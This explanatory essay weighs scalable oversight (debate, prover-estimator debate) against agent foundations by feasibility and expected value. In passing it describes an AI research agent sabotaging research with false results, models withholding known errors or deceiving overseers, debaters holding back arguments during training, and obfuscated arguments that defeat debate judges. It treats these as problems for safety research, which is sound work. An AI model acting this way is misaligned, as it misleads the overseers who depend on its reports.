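# Feasibility as a factor in choosing an AI safety research direction

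## What are scalable oversight and agent foundations, and what does feasibility mean here?

AI alignment is the technical problem of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable AI systems so that they produce the outcomes their creators want and no others (Rice and Manheim, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, 2022). *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This definition is stricter because creators can want harmful things. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also covers governance and nearer-term accidents such as self-driving car crashes.

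No researcher can work on all of AI safety. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical work on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas and lists a shortage of skilled researchers among the field's bottlenecks. Running experiments on language models takes programming and computing power, while proving theorems about agents takes logic and probability theory, so a few years spent on one contribute little to the other. A research direction is a line of work with a shared problem and shared methods that a researcher could spend years on. When people compare directions by how likely they are to deliver, they often place scalable oversight and agent foundations at opposite ends.

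### Scalable oversight

A common way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. People can compare outputs without being able to produce a good one themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person may be unable to control by hand but can easily recognise. Problems arise when people cannot judge the output either. A long proof or a large program may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find, and RLHF then rewards the output because it looks right.

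Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, usually helped by AI, judge and correct AI work they could not check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on getting the most out of limited human time for oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of what the task requires. A method could save supervisors time without helping them judge work that exceeds their skill.

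Debate is the best-known proposal for scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Each system chooses its own answer at the start, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. One system, Alice, claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge does not know what most of these words mean, so the debate continues until Alice and Bob disagree about a single inference, for example whether "the free functor is unique" follows from three statements about functors that both accept. A judge with basic mathematics can check this inference without knowing what a functor is. Alice cannot move her complaint to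 another page, because she committed at the outset to where the first mistake was.

The narrowing can be fast. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many prime numbers there are in a range and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and so on. For the numbers up to 2²⁰, a little over a million, 20 halvings leave one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Otherwise, the judge only has to add and subtract.

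*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the judge in such a game assesses the arguments without doing the underlying task. In amplification, a person instead splits a hard question into easier ones, has an AI answer those, and combines the answers. Recursive reward modelling uses other trained models for parts of the judging, and process reward models score the steps of the reasoning as well as the result.

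Eliciting latent knowledge, a related problem, means getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check the report. Suppose a model has noticed the mistake on page 1729 but doesn't report it. Debate relies on an opponent to point it out. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety describes the hope of reading such knowledge directly from the model's internal activations, which would let people supervise a model that is trying to deceive them.

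A good debate protocol does not make anyone safer by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the missing steps for one situation, in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The steps are roughly as follows.

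1. The developer confines the agent to a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. In symbols, ρk must be small next to the total value at stake, where ρ bounds the loss from any single decision and k is the delay before retraining.
2. The developer trains the agent with a debate game in which honest answers are the best strategy for both sides.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the agent has not held back good arguments during training in order to avoid learning from them.
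4. Training continues after deployment, so that the error rate stays low as the agent meets new questions.

If all of this works, the developer can put an upper limit on the share of bad outputs, and the setting can tolerate that share. Risk falls when developers train and deploy their systems this way.

The route depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This would not hold for an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any realistic amount of computation. In the proof example, Alice might be quite sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which page contains the error. Buhl and colleagues add that the human judgements at the end of the process must be reliable enough. If people reward a wrong answer to the final, simple question, narrowing the dispute to that question doesn't help.

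### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what it means to be an agent that reasons, decides and holds goals. Researchers want to base the design of safe agents on that understanding. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda. MIRI calls the central part "highly reliable agent design".

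*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the central difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he can work out what each sequence of button presses would lead to and choose the best one. Emmy is playing real life. Because she is part of the world she is trying to affect, she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

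If Emmy's memory has m bits, it has 2ᵐ possible states. The world contains those m bits and at least one more, so it has at least 2ᵐ⁺¹ states if all the bits can vary freely. Some different states of the world must therefore correspond to the same state of Emmy's memory, however she uses it.

This matters because the standard theory of learning assumes an agent like Alexei. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a collection of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and rules out the ones that its observations contradict. Emmy's collection cannot include the true world, because she has no room for even one complete description of it, and several of the theory's guarantees fail without it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, avoids this problem because it is outside its environment. It considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments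 it considers could contain it.

Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four subproblems, one of which is how an agent can model a world from the inside. Another is decision theory, where the problem is what it means for Emmy to compare two actions when her choice is itself a fact about the world that she might be able to predict. Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor and needs it to keep to the original goals. Subsystem alignment concerns the parts of an agent, which may start to pursue their own goals.

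It is less obvious how engineers would use any of this. Soares and Fallenstein explain with an analogy to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. Building the full tree is infeasible, so the description is not a usable program. But a programmer who understands the tree knows what a practical shortcut is approximating, so they have some reason to trust a shortcut that seems to work. The hope for AI is similar. Researchers would first state exactly what problem an embedded agent faces and what an ideal solution looks like. They would then use that to explain why some practical design can be expected to behave well in untested situations, and developers would build to that design.

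Advocates differ over how much the theory has to deliver, and Rice and Manheim sort their arguments into four cases. The weakest is that the work has some incidental use, for instance in understanding how flawed decision procedures could make an AI system fail. The "deconfusion" case is that people must become less confused about agency before they can align anything, even if no exact theory results. The other two cases require an exact theory. For precise specification, the theory must be good enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up. For prediction, it must cover any system, including neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow. Prediction is far more demanding, so someone who asks whether agent foundations is feasible should say which case they mean.

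Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, expects theory to produce something between a vague insight and a direct calculation. *How theory can help AI safety* compares the results the group hopes for with those of computational complexity. Engineers who learn that a problem has no fast exact algorithm can turn to approximations instead of looking for one, without computing a single running time. A similar theorem about agents might show that some way of training them makes a bad outcome extremely improbable. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes another possible result, a way to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent, which people could use in safety evaluations.

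All the ambitious versions assume that the theory still holds when it is applied to a running system. Rice and Manheim describe this problem in terms of "levels of indirection", where each step between a theorem and its use adds an assumption that has to hold, and an imprecise theory may not remain accurate over more than one step. A correct theorem about idealised agents can fail to protect anyone if the systems that companies train are not close enough to those agents.

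### Four senses of feasibility

Feasibility is the umbrella term for whether a direction can deliver. People use it for at least four questions.

Solvability is whether the problem has a solution. There may be no rules for debate under which the honest debater always wins with human judges. In agent foundations, it is hard even to say what would count as a solution, because the field has no generally agreed concepts or methods, as Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* acknowledges.

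Tractability is the progress that one more unit of effort produces. It can be high even on a problem that nobody will ever fully solve. Perfect chess by exhaustive search is out of reach, but programmers still got better play from more work. A claim about tractability means little unless it specifies an amount of effort and a time period. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed experts on whether about $10 million more over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. Soares and Fallenstein called a problem tractable if it was concrete and allowed immediate progress, and they counted their own topics as tractable by that test. A problem can pass their test and fail the survey's if a mathematician can start on it tomorrow but will have nothing measurable to show in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their wording disadvantages slow research directions.

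Timeliness is whether a result arrives before the AI systems it is meant for. This depends on timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein worried that people might build generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to align them.

Personal fit is how productive a given person would be in a research direction, compared with others who might do the work. Because their fit may differ, a logician and a machine-learning engineer can agree on everything else about agent foundations and still be right to make different choices about whether to work on it.

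Suppose a theorem about self-modifying agents can certainly be proved. The present team would need twelve years, and a team twice the size would need eight. The problem is solvable and extra effort helps, but if developers will build such agents in five years, both teams would finish too late.

### Importance, neglectedness and side-effects

Feasibility is only one factor in a direction's expected value. Another is importance, which is how much risk would fall if researchers solved the problem and developers used the solution. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues includes both conditions. Its respondents rated whether resolving an area's core challenges "and implementing the resulting solutions" would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.

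Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification, the mathematical checking of software, was crucial for very reliable programs, but they left it out of their agenda because an active community was already working on it.

A capability side-effect occurs when safety work speeds up general AI progress or deployment. Capabilities are the general abilities of AI systems, such as reasoning, planning and doing research, and the literature often calls the side-effect a capabilities externality. Scalable oversight can have this effect because a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge could make a model both more honest and more capable on those tasks. Soares and Fallenstein tried to limit the overlap between safety and capabilities work by restricting their agenda to "focused tools", which are useful for building aligned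 systems in particular and not intelligent systems in general. These tools are not always easy to distinguish from general ones, since a sound theory of how a small agent should learn about a large world might also help someone build a better learner.

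## How does feasibility enter the expected value of a research direction?

The expected value of a research direction is the good each possible outcome would do, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up over all the outcomes. A 1% chance of removing a risk altogether therefore has the same expected value as a guaranteed 1% cut in that risk. Feasibility acts as a multiplier, so halving the chance of success halves the expected value of the work, however important the problem is.

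### Three ratios

Someone choosing a direction wants to know how much good one more researcher-year would do there, which is hard to estimate in one step. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for effective altruists, Holden Karnofsky split the question into importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013. He was working for GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then published a version with numbers, using definitions that Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had developed in late 2014:

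- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

When you multiply these factors, both percentages cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the good done per extra person or dollar.

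Suppose a full solution to a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, so each 1% of it is worth 10, and a 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of the problem. If the field has 50 researchers, one more increases effort by 2%, and that person's year of work is worth 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units.

Tractability here means progress per percentage increase in effort. People usually have in mind progress per extra researcher-year, which is tractability times neglectedness.

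In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) admitted that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, since he had only added terms that cancel out, but argued that the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Neglectedness is 1 divided by the total work being done, so it is ten times lower in a field of 500 people than in a field of 50. He also warned that "high priority" can refer to how much effort an area should get in total or to how much good the next bit of effort would do. The three ratios measure only the second. Someone could think that the world should put far more total effort into scalable oversight than into agent foundations, and still think that the next researcher should work on agent foundations.

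80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores tractability by the fraction of the remaining problem we would expect to solve if direct effort doubled. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that this measure replaced a qualitative score. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem gets the same score as a certain 10% reduction. The scores are logarithmic, with two points for every factor of ten, so users add them instead of multiplying. The scoring tables cover eight orders of magnitude for importance and six for neglectedness, but only four for tractability.

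Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, had reached the same three factors without setting out to. He compared spending a dollar on research today with spending it a year later. Suppose z is the total spent on the problem so far, and a dollar spent today has a k/z chance of producing the solution this year. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the expected benefit of spending the dollar today is kB/z. B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness and k is its tractability.

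When other people are also funding the work, his formula becomes

value per dollar ≈ (B / R) × p / ln(y/z)

where R is current annual spending and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt tried B = $1,000 billion a year, R = $5 billion, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, each dollar would bring about $22 of benefit.

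This model assumes that other funders don't react to what you do, that the solution arrives all at once, and that a solution is worth the same whenever it comes. The last assumption may be reasonable for fusion, but it is a poor one for alignment, where a late solution may be worth very little.

The three-ratio version works only if every percentage point of the problem solved is worth the same, and half of a debate protocol might not protect anyone. Reading "percentage solved" as "chance of solving the problem" avoids this difficulty and is the natural reading for research. *Against neglectedness* objects to 80,000 Hours' definitions of both solvability and neglectedness and argues that neglectedness gets too much weight. How much weight neglectedness deserves depends on how quickly returns diminish.

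### Why returns to research might be logarithmic

Returns are logarithmic if every doubling of total effort yields the same expected progress. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then achieves as much as going from 100 to 200, so each added researcher-year achieves a tenth as much in the larger field. This is the case in which a problem's tractability stays fixed as people join and dividing by the size of the field is exactly right.

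One argument for it starts from ignorance. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that yields nothing until total effort reaches some threshold D, and then yields completely. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. He suggests a test for this degree of ignorance: there should be no X for which you are more than 30% confident that D lies between X and 10X. Your probabilities for D, drawn on a logarithmic scale, then form a wide and fairly smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat box running from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that might be needed. The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is

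ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

which goes up by the same amount with every doubling of z.

For example, suppose a problem will take between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years and nobody knows more than that. Each doubling in that range has a prior chance of ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%, of containing the solution. If researchers have already spent z researcher-years without success, the next one has a chance of 1 / (z × ln(y/z)) of solving the problem, where y is the upper limit of 1,000. That chance is 2.2% after 10 researcher-years and 0.43% after 100.

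The reasoning in the box fails when people know more about the task than it assumes. If a task includes 1,000 units of routine work on top of the unknown part, the first 500 units can't finish it. If a slow method would certainly work at 100,000 units, a large share of the probability is at that point.

In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt makes a different argument, about whole fields. He imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. He assumes that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. The field then has about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 100 as of difficulty 100 to 1,000, with about the same total benefit, but the harder batch takes ten times as much effort. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold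 increase in effort therefore adds about the same benefit.

This holds less well if researchers work on everything in parallel. One of his simulations had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it.

The historical evidence roughly fits logarithmic returns, which predict steady output from exponentially growing inputs. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's 1978 observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt grants that there may be causes besides drug companies running out of easy targets.

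It's less clear that this applies to the two directions compared here, because both are young. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. Under a square-root law, doubling a field lowers the value of the next researcher-year by about 29%, compared with 50% under a logarithmic law. An undersized field would then have a smaller advantage than the three ratios imply.

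Other curves are possible. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows a power law, and people take the best ones first, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to total spending raised to the power −η. Returns are logarithmic when η = 1. Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's grants, which means that doubling the spending lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 23%. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he was still drawn to his own model when it came to finding important breakthroughs, but that a power law might describe opportunities to fund research, because there are so many ways to pay for mediocre work.

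If returns are constant or increasing, the next researcher may do as much good in a crowded field as in an empty one, or more. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder replace neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work changes the value of more work. Leverage can handle all of these cases, but someone has to estimate it.

### How much can tractability vary?

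In a 2022 post listed in the EA Forum's *Tractability* entry, Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that most problems people seriously consider lie within about a hundredfold range of tractability. If he's right, there is a limit to how large a difference in importance low feasibility can cancel out.

Kwa starts from a baseline problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about 1,000 times the present effort, for the same 10% chance. He thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be nearly certain to be solved with one doubling, but people rarely find such a problem that is also large and neglected. Tractability therefore usually stays within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

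On Kwa's view, someone who says that agent foundations matters 300 times more than another direction but is 1,000 times less tractable must believe one of three unusual things: that returns to the work are far from logarithmic, that the problem may have no solution, or that nobody has a plan of attack. These are serious possibilities for agent foundations, given its lack of agreed concepts and methods. The hundredfold range therefore doesn't settle whether the direction is feasible, but a sceptic who claims a larger difference in tractability needs to argue for at least one of the three.

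Cotton-Barratt's 2014 formula shows more exactly where this disagreement lies. It defines tractability as p / ln(y/z), times a correction that can fall close to zero if success is out of reach for now. The logarithm has little effect. If one person thinks the field needs 10 times the effort spent so far and another thinks it needs 1,000 times, the logarithms are 2.3 and 6.9, so a hundredfold disagreement about the work remaining changes tractability only threefold. But p and the correction can be arbitrarily close to zero. Cotton-Barratt's examples are perpetual motion machines, which are probably impossible, and sending people to other stars, which nobody can do soon.

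Even a modest chance that a problem has no solution greatly lowers the chance that further work will succeed. In the earlier example with a range of 1 to 1,000 researcher-years, a team that has spent 100 researcher-years without success should expect a 30% chance of solving the problem by the time it has doubled its total effort, if it is sure a solution exists. If the team initially thought there was a 50% chance that no solution existed, the chance is 7.5%.

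The hundredfold range also applies only to tractability as the framework defines it, which is progress per percentage increase in effort. One researcher-year can achieve fifty times as much in one direction as in another that is equally tractable in this sense, because the second has already received fifty times as much work.

### When importance depends on the world

So far importance has been a single number, but how much a result helps may depend on facts about AI that nobody knows yet. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth says he thinks we probably survive if this process works for AI alignment. Most of the risk is therefore in worlds where it fails, and he concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should generally focus on those worlds.

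A formula can hold both cases at once:

value = T × Σ p(w) × I(w) − X

T is the chance that a researcher-year leads to success, so it already combines tractability with neglectedness. The sum runs over possible worlds, where p(w) is the probability of world w and I(w) is the value of success in that world. X is the harm from capability side-effects, and researchers disagree about its size.

This example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. In world A, people can correct errors as they appear. In world B, the first critical system must be right. Scalable oversight does most of its good in A, where helping people notice errors is most of what is needed. Agent foundations does most of its good in B, where developers need a reason to trust a design before testing it. X is zero for both.

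| Direction | T | I in world A | I in world B | Value if p(A) = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalable oversight | 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.082 |
| Agent foundations | 0.2% | 1 | 30 | 0.0136 |

For scalable oversight the sum is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and 1% of that is 0.082. For agent foundations it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8, and 0.2% of that is 0.0136. The two directions have similar average importance, so scalable oversight is ahead by a factor of six almost entirely because a year of work on it is five times as likely to succeed.

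The ranking reverses if world B is likely enough. Writing p for p(A), the two directions are equal when

0.01 × (10p + 1 − p) = 0.002 × (p + 30 × (1 − p))

which gives p ≈ 0.34. Below that, agent foundations is worth more. Alternatively, keep p(A) at 0.8 and raise the T of agent foundations. It draws level at 0.082 / 6.8, or about 1.2%, six times the assumed figure.

Wentworth's argument concerns a different cell of the table, the value of 10 for oversight research in world A. If engineers in that world would find and fix the errors anyway, an extra year of oversight research adds little, and 10 is far too high. At p(A) = 0.8, the value would have to fall below about 1.45 for agent foundations to have the higher expected value. An advocate of scalable oversight has to explain what the research would add in world A beyond what companies would do anyway.

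*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects that Wentworth treats the probabilities as given, although people's actions before advanced AI arrives can change which world they end up in. The formula above makes the same mistake if p(w) stays fixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher-year of some work raises p(A) by a tenth of a percentage point, and that world A is 50 units better than world B. That year has an expected value of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 from the shift alone, more than three times the value of agent foundations in the table.

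It is still unclear how likely world A is. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully iterate towards one that fully accepts correction. It takes the possibility seriously, but still describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

### When importance and tractability vary together

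The formula has one T for all worlds. That is a simplification, because a fact that makes a problem matter more can also make it easier or harder. T then has to go inside the sum:

value = Σ p(w) × T(w) × I(w) − X

Multiplying average importance by average tractability gives the wrong expected value whenever the two vary together. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, success is worth 10 and a researcher-year has a 2% chance of achieving it. In the other, success is worth nothing and the chance is 0%. The average importance is 5 and the average chance is 1%, so the product of the averages is 0.05. The true expected value is 0.5 × 10 × 2% + 0.5 × 0 × 0% = 0.10, twice as much. The difference is the covariance of tractability and importance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. If the two chances were swapped, the averages would be the same but the true value would be zero.

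This could easily matter for the two directions in the running example. Suppose both kinds of research are harder in world B, where nobody gets to learn from failed attempts, so that T is 1.2% in A and 0.2% in B for scalable oversight, and 0.24% and 0.04% for agent foundations. With p(A) at 0.8, their averages are still 1% and 0.2%. But the value of scalable oversight rises from 0.082 to 0.096, while that of agent foundations drops from 0.0136 to 0.0043, because its successes now come mostly in the world where they are needed least. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* gives a reason to expect a gap like this between the worlds: errors build up in long chains of reasoning when there are no experiments to check them against.

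A defender of agent foundations could believe the reverse. The dangerous systems in world B may be dangerous because they resemble the theory's idealised agents, which would make theorems about those agents easier to apply there. If T is 0.1% in A and 0.6% in B, the average is again 0.2%, and the value is 0.037.

Separate ratings of importance and tractability don't show whether a research area is tractable in the same worlds in which it is important. To find that out, you have to estimate T and I in each world. Dan Hendrycks and his co-author use separate ratings in a post from a series on "pragmatic" AI safety. They give each research area one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and discuss capability side-effects under another heading. The four alignment areas on their list, which include honest AI and automated moral philosophy, all get three dots for importance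 and three for neglectedness. They differ only in tractability, where automated moral philosophy gets one dot and the others get two.

### What if the inputs are guesses?

Nobody has measured the chance that a researcher-year of agent foundations succeeds, or the probability of world B. 80,000 Hours concedes that estimates of this kind are usually so uncertain that different assumptions can greatly change the conclusion, and that an incomplete model may mislead people who would have done better using common sense. It treats a score difference of three points or less, about a factor of 30, as a close call. By that standard, the sixfold lead in the invented example is also a close call.

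Anyone who picks a direction is already guessing, and writing out the calculation shows which guess most affects the result. Here is how far each input in the invented example would have to change, with the others held fixed, for agent foundations to come out ahead.

| Input | Assumed | Ranking reverses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p(A) | 0.8 | below 0.34 |
| T of agent foundations | 0.2% | above 1.2% |
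| T of scalable oversight | 1% | below 0.17% |
| I of agent foundations in B | 30 | above 201 |
| I of scalable oversight in A | 10 | below 1.45 |
| I of scalable oversight in B | 1 | never |
| X of scalable oversight | 0 | above 0.068 |

Arguing about how useful scalable oversight would be in world B is pointless, because the ranking stays the same even if it would be useless there. The T of agent foundations deserves more attention, because few people could rule out that their estimate of it is off by a factor of six.

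That uncertainty also affects which value of T to use in the formula. Suppose you think the T of agent foundations is about 0.2% but could be off by a factor of ten either way, so that 0.02% and 2% are equally likely. The expected value depends on the average of those two, 1.01%, which makes agent foundations worth 0.069, nearly as much as scalable oversight. Someone who uses their middle guess instead undervalues the direction they are less sure about.

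Changing one input at a time can make the ranking look more robust than it is. Lowering p(A) to 0.6 doesn't reverse the ranking, and neither does raising the T of agent foundations to 0.6%. Making both changes does reverse it, with agent foundations at 0.076 and scalable oversight at 0.064. The table also doesn't account for a possible third world that nobody thought of.

Still, the calculation can show two people whether their disagreement about p(A) affects which direction to choose. If they accept the other inputs and one puts p(A) at 0.9 while the other puts it at 0.5, both should choose scalable oversight, so they can stop arguing about p(A). If the second person's figure is 0.2, they need to discuss it.

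## How feasible has scalable oversight proved?

In the invented example, a researcher-year of scalable oversight had a 1% chance of success. Eight years of work on debate show how fast researchers have made progress and on which parts of the problem, but the true figure can't be calculated from the record.

### What the theory promised

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources it takes to answer them, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system may submit an answer for H to check, H can also handle NP, which includes questions whose answers seem hard to find but are easy to check. If a second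 system may reply, Alice wins when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question, x is her argument and y is Bob's reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of rounds, H can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is one example.

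This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and added one small experiment, in which a judge program guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. Neither system could lie about a pixel, so the experiment left out much of what makes arguments in words hard to judge.

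### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were human. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous wording, so the team changed the rules. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater ask a saved copy of the opponent what an earlier statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

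The team had no fix for obfuscated arguments. In a small example adapted from the prime-number cases that researchers use to explain the problem, Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob can show that it isn't without finding a factor, because 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime p, and 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ does not leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051.

Alice answers that if 8,051 had factors, one of them would be between 2 and 89, because 90² is larger than 8,051. She divides these 88 numbers into eight blocks of 11 and claims of each block that it contains no factor. Seven of these claims are true, but the one about 79 to 89 is false, since 8,051 = 83 × 97.

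Bob now has to say which block contains the factor. With a number this small, he can try every division. With a 617-digit number such as RSA-2048, both debaters can run the remainder test, but neither can find the factors. If Bob has to guess, he has a 1 in 8 chance of picking the right block and then a 1 in 11 chance of picking the right number in it, so he exposes Alice in one debate out of 88. In the other 87, the judge sees her defend a true statement.

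A judge might learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is well known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano found the physics cases harder to tell apart, because honest arguments were also long and fragile. The team had written out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 statements. A judge who is 97% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 40% sure that all 30 are right, or 74% sure if they are 99% sure of each step. A judge who rejected every long, fragile argument would reject many true ones.

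Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument that is either small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. If they are right, this limits which questions debate can answer, even with better-trained debaters.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

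### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a statement a human can judge. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses the same amount if she gets it wrong.

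In the example, Bob can say that one of the eight blocks contains a factor and that he doesn't know which. Each of Alice's claims then has a 7/8 chance of being true, which fits Bob's view that 8,051 is not prime. Suppose Alice picks a block at random, says that 7/8 is too low, and a judge settles the question immediately. Her expected reward is

7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0

so she gains nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate either.

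Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument, so the theorem has a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4. Alice's eight claims about factors would have ρ = 8, because her conclusion depends on all of them and their probabilities of being wrong can add up.

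The second assumption is that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. When both assumptions hold, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. Even if neither assumption holds, some Bob can always hold down a dishonest Alice's average reward with a limited amount of extra computation. The protocol rejects arguments that are true but unstable, which makes debate less useful but doesn't cause it to accept a false one.

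Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Suppose each claim has eight subclaims and the debate lasts five rounds. A Bob who chooses subclaims at random finds a single flaw on average once in 8⁵ = 32,768 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ⁵, which is 32 if ρ = 2.

The paper's guarantee about training applies only if its assumptions almost always hold. Alice is guaranteed to answer correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if each assumption fails on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. For 95% accuracy, ε is 1%, so with ρ = 2 and d = 5, each assumption may fail on at most one question in 6,400. With ρ = 4, as in the drug example, the limit is about one in 410,000. Training also has to converge to within a similarly small margin of the game's equilibrium. Debate might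 work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also shows that a good Bob exists without showing how to train him. It constructs Bob with a procedure that consults the true answers at each step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 17 million for eight, so Alice has to break claims into very few subclaims.

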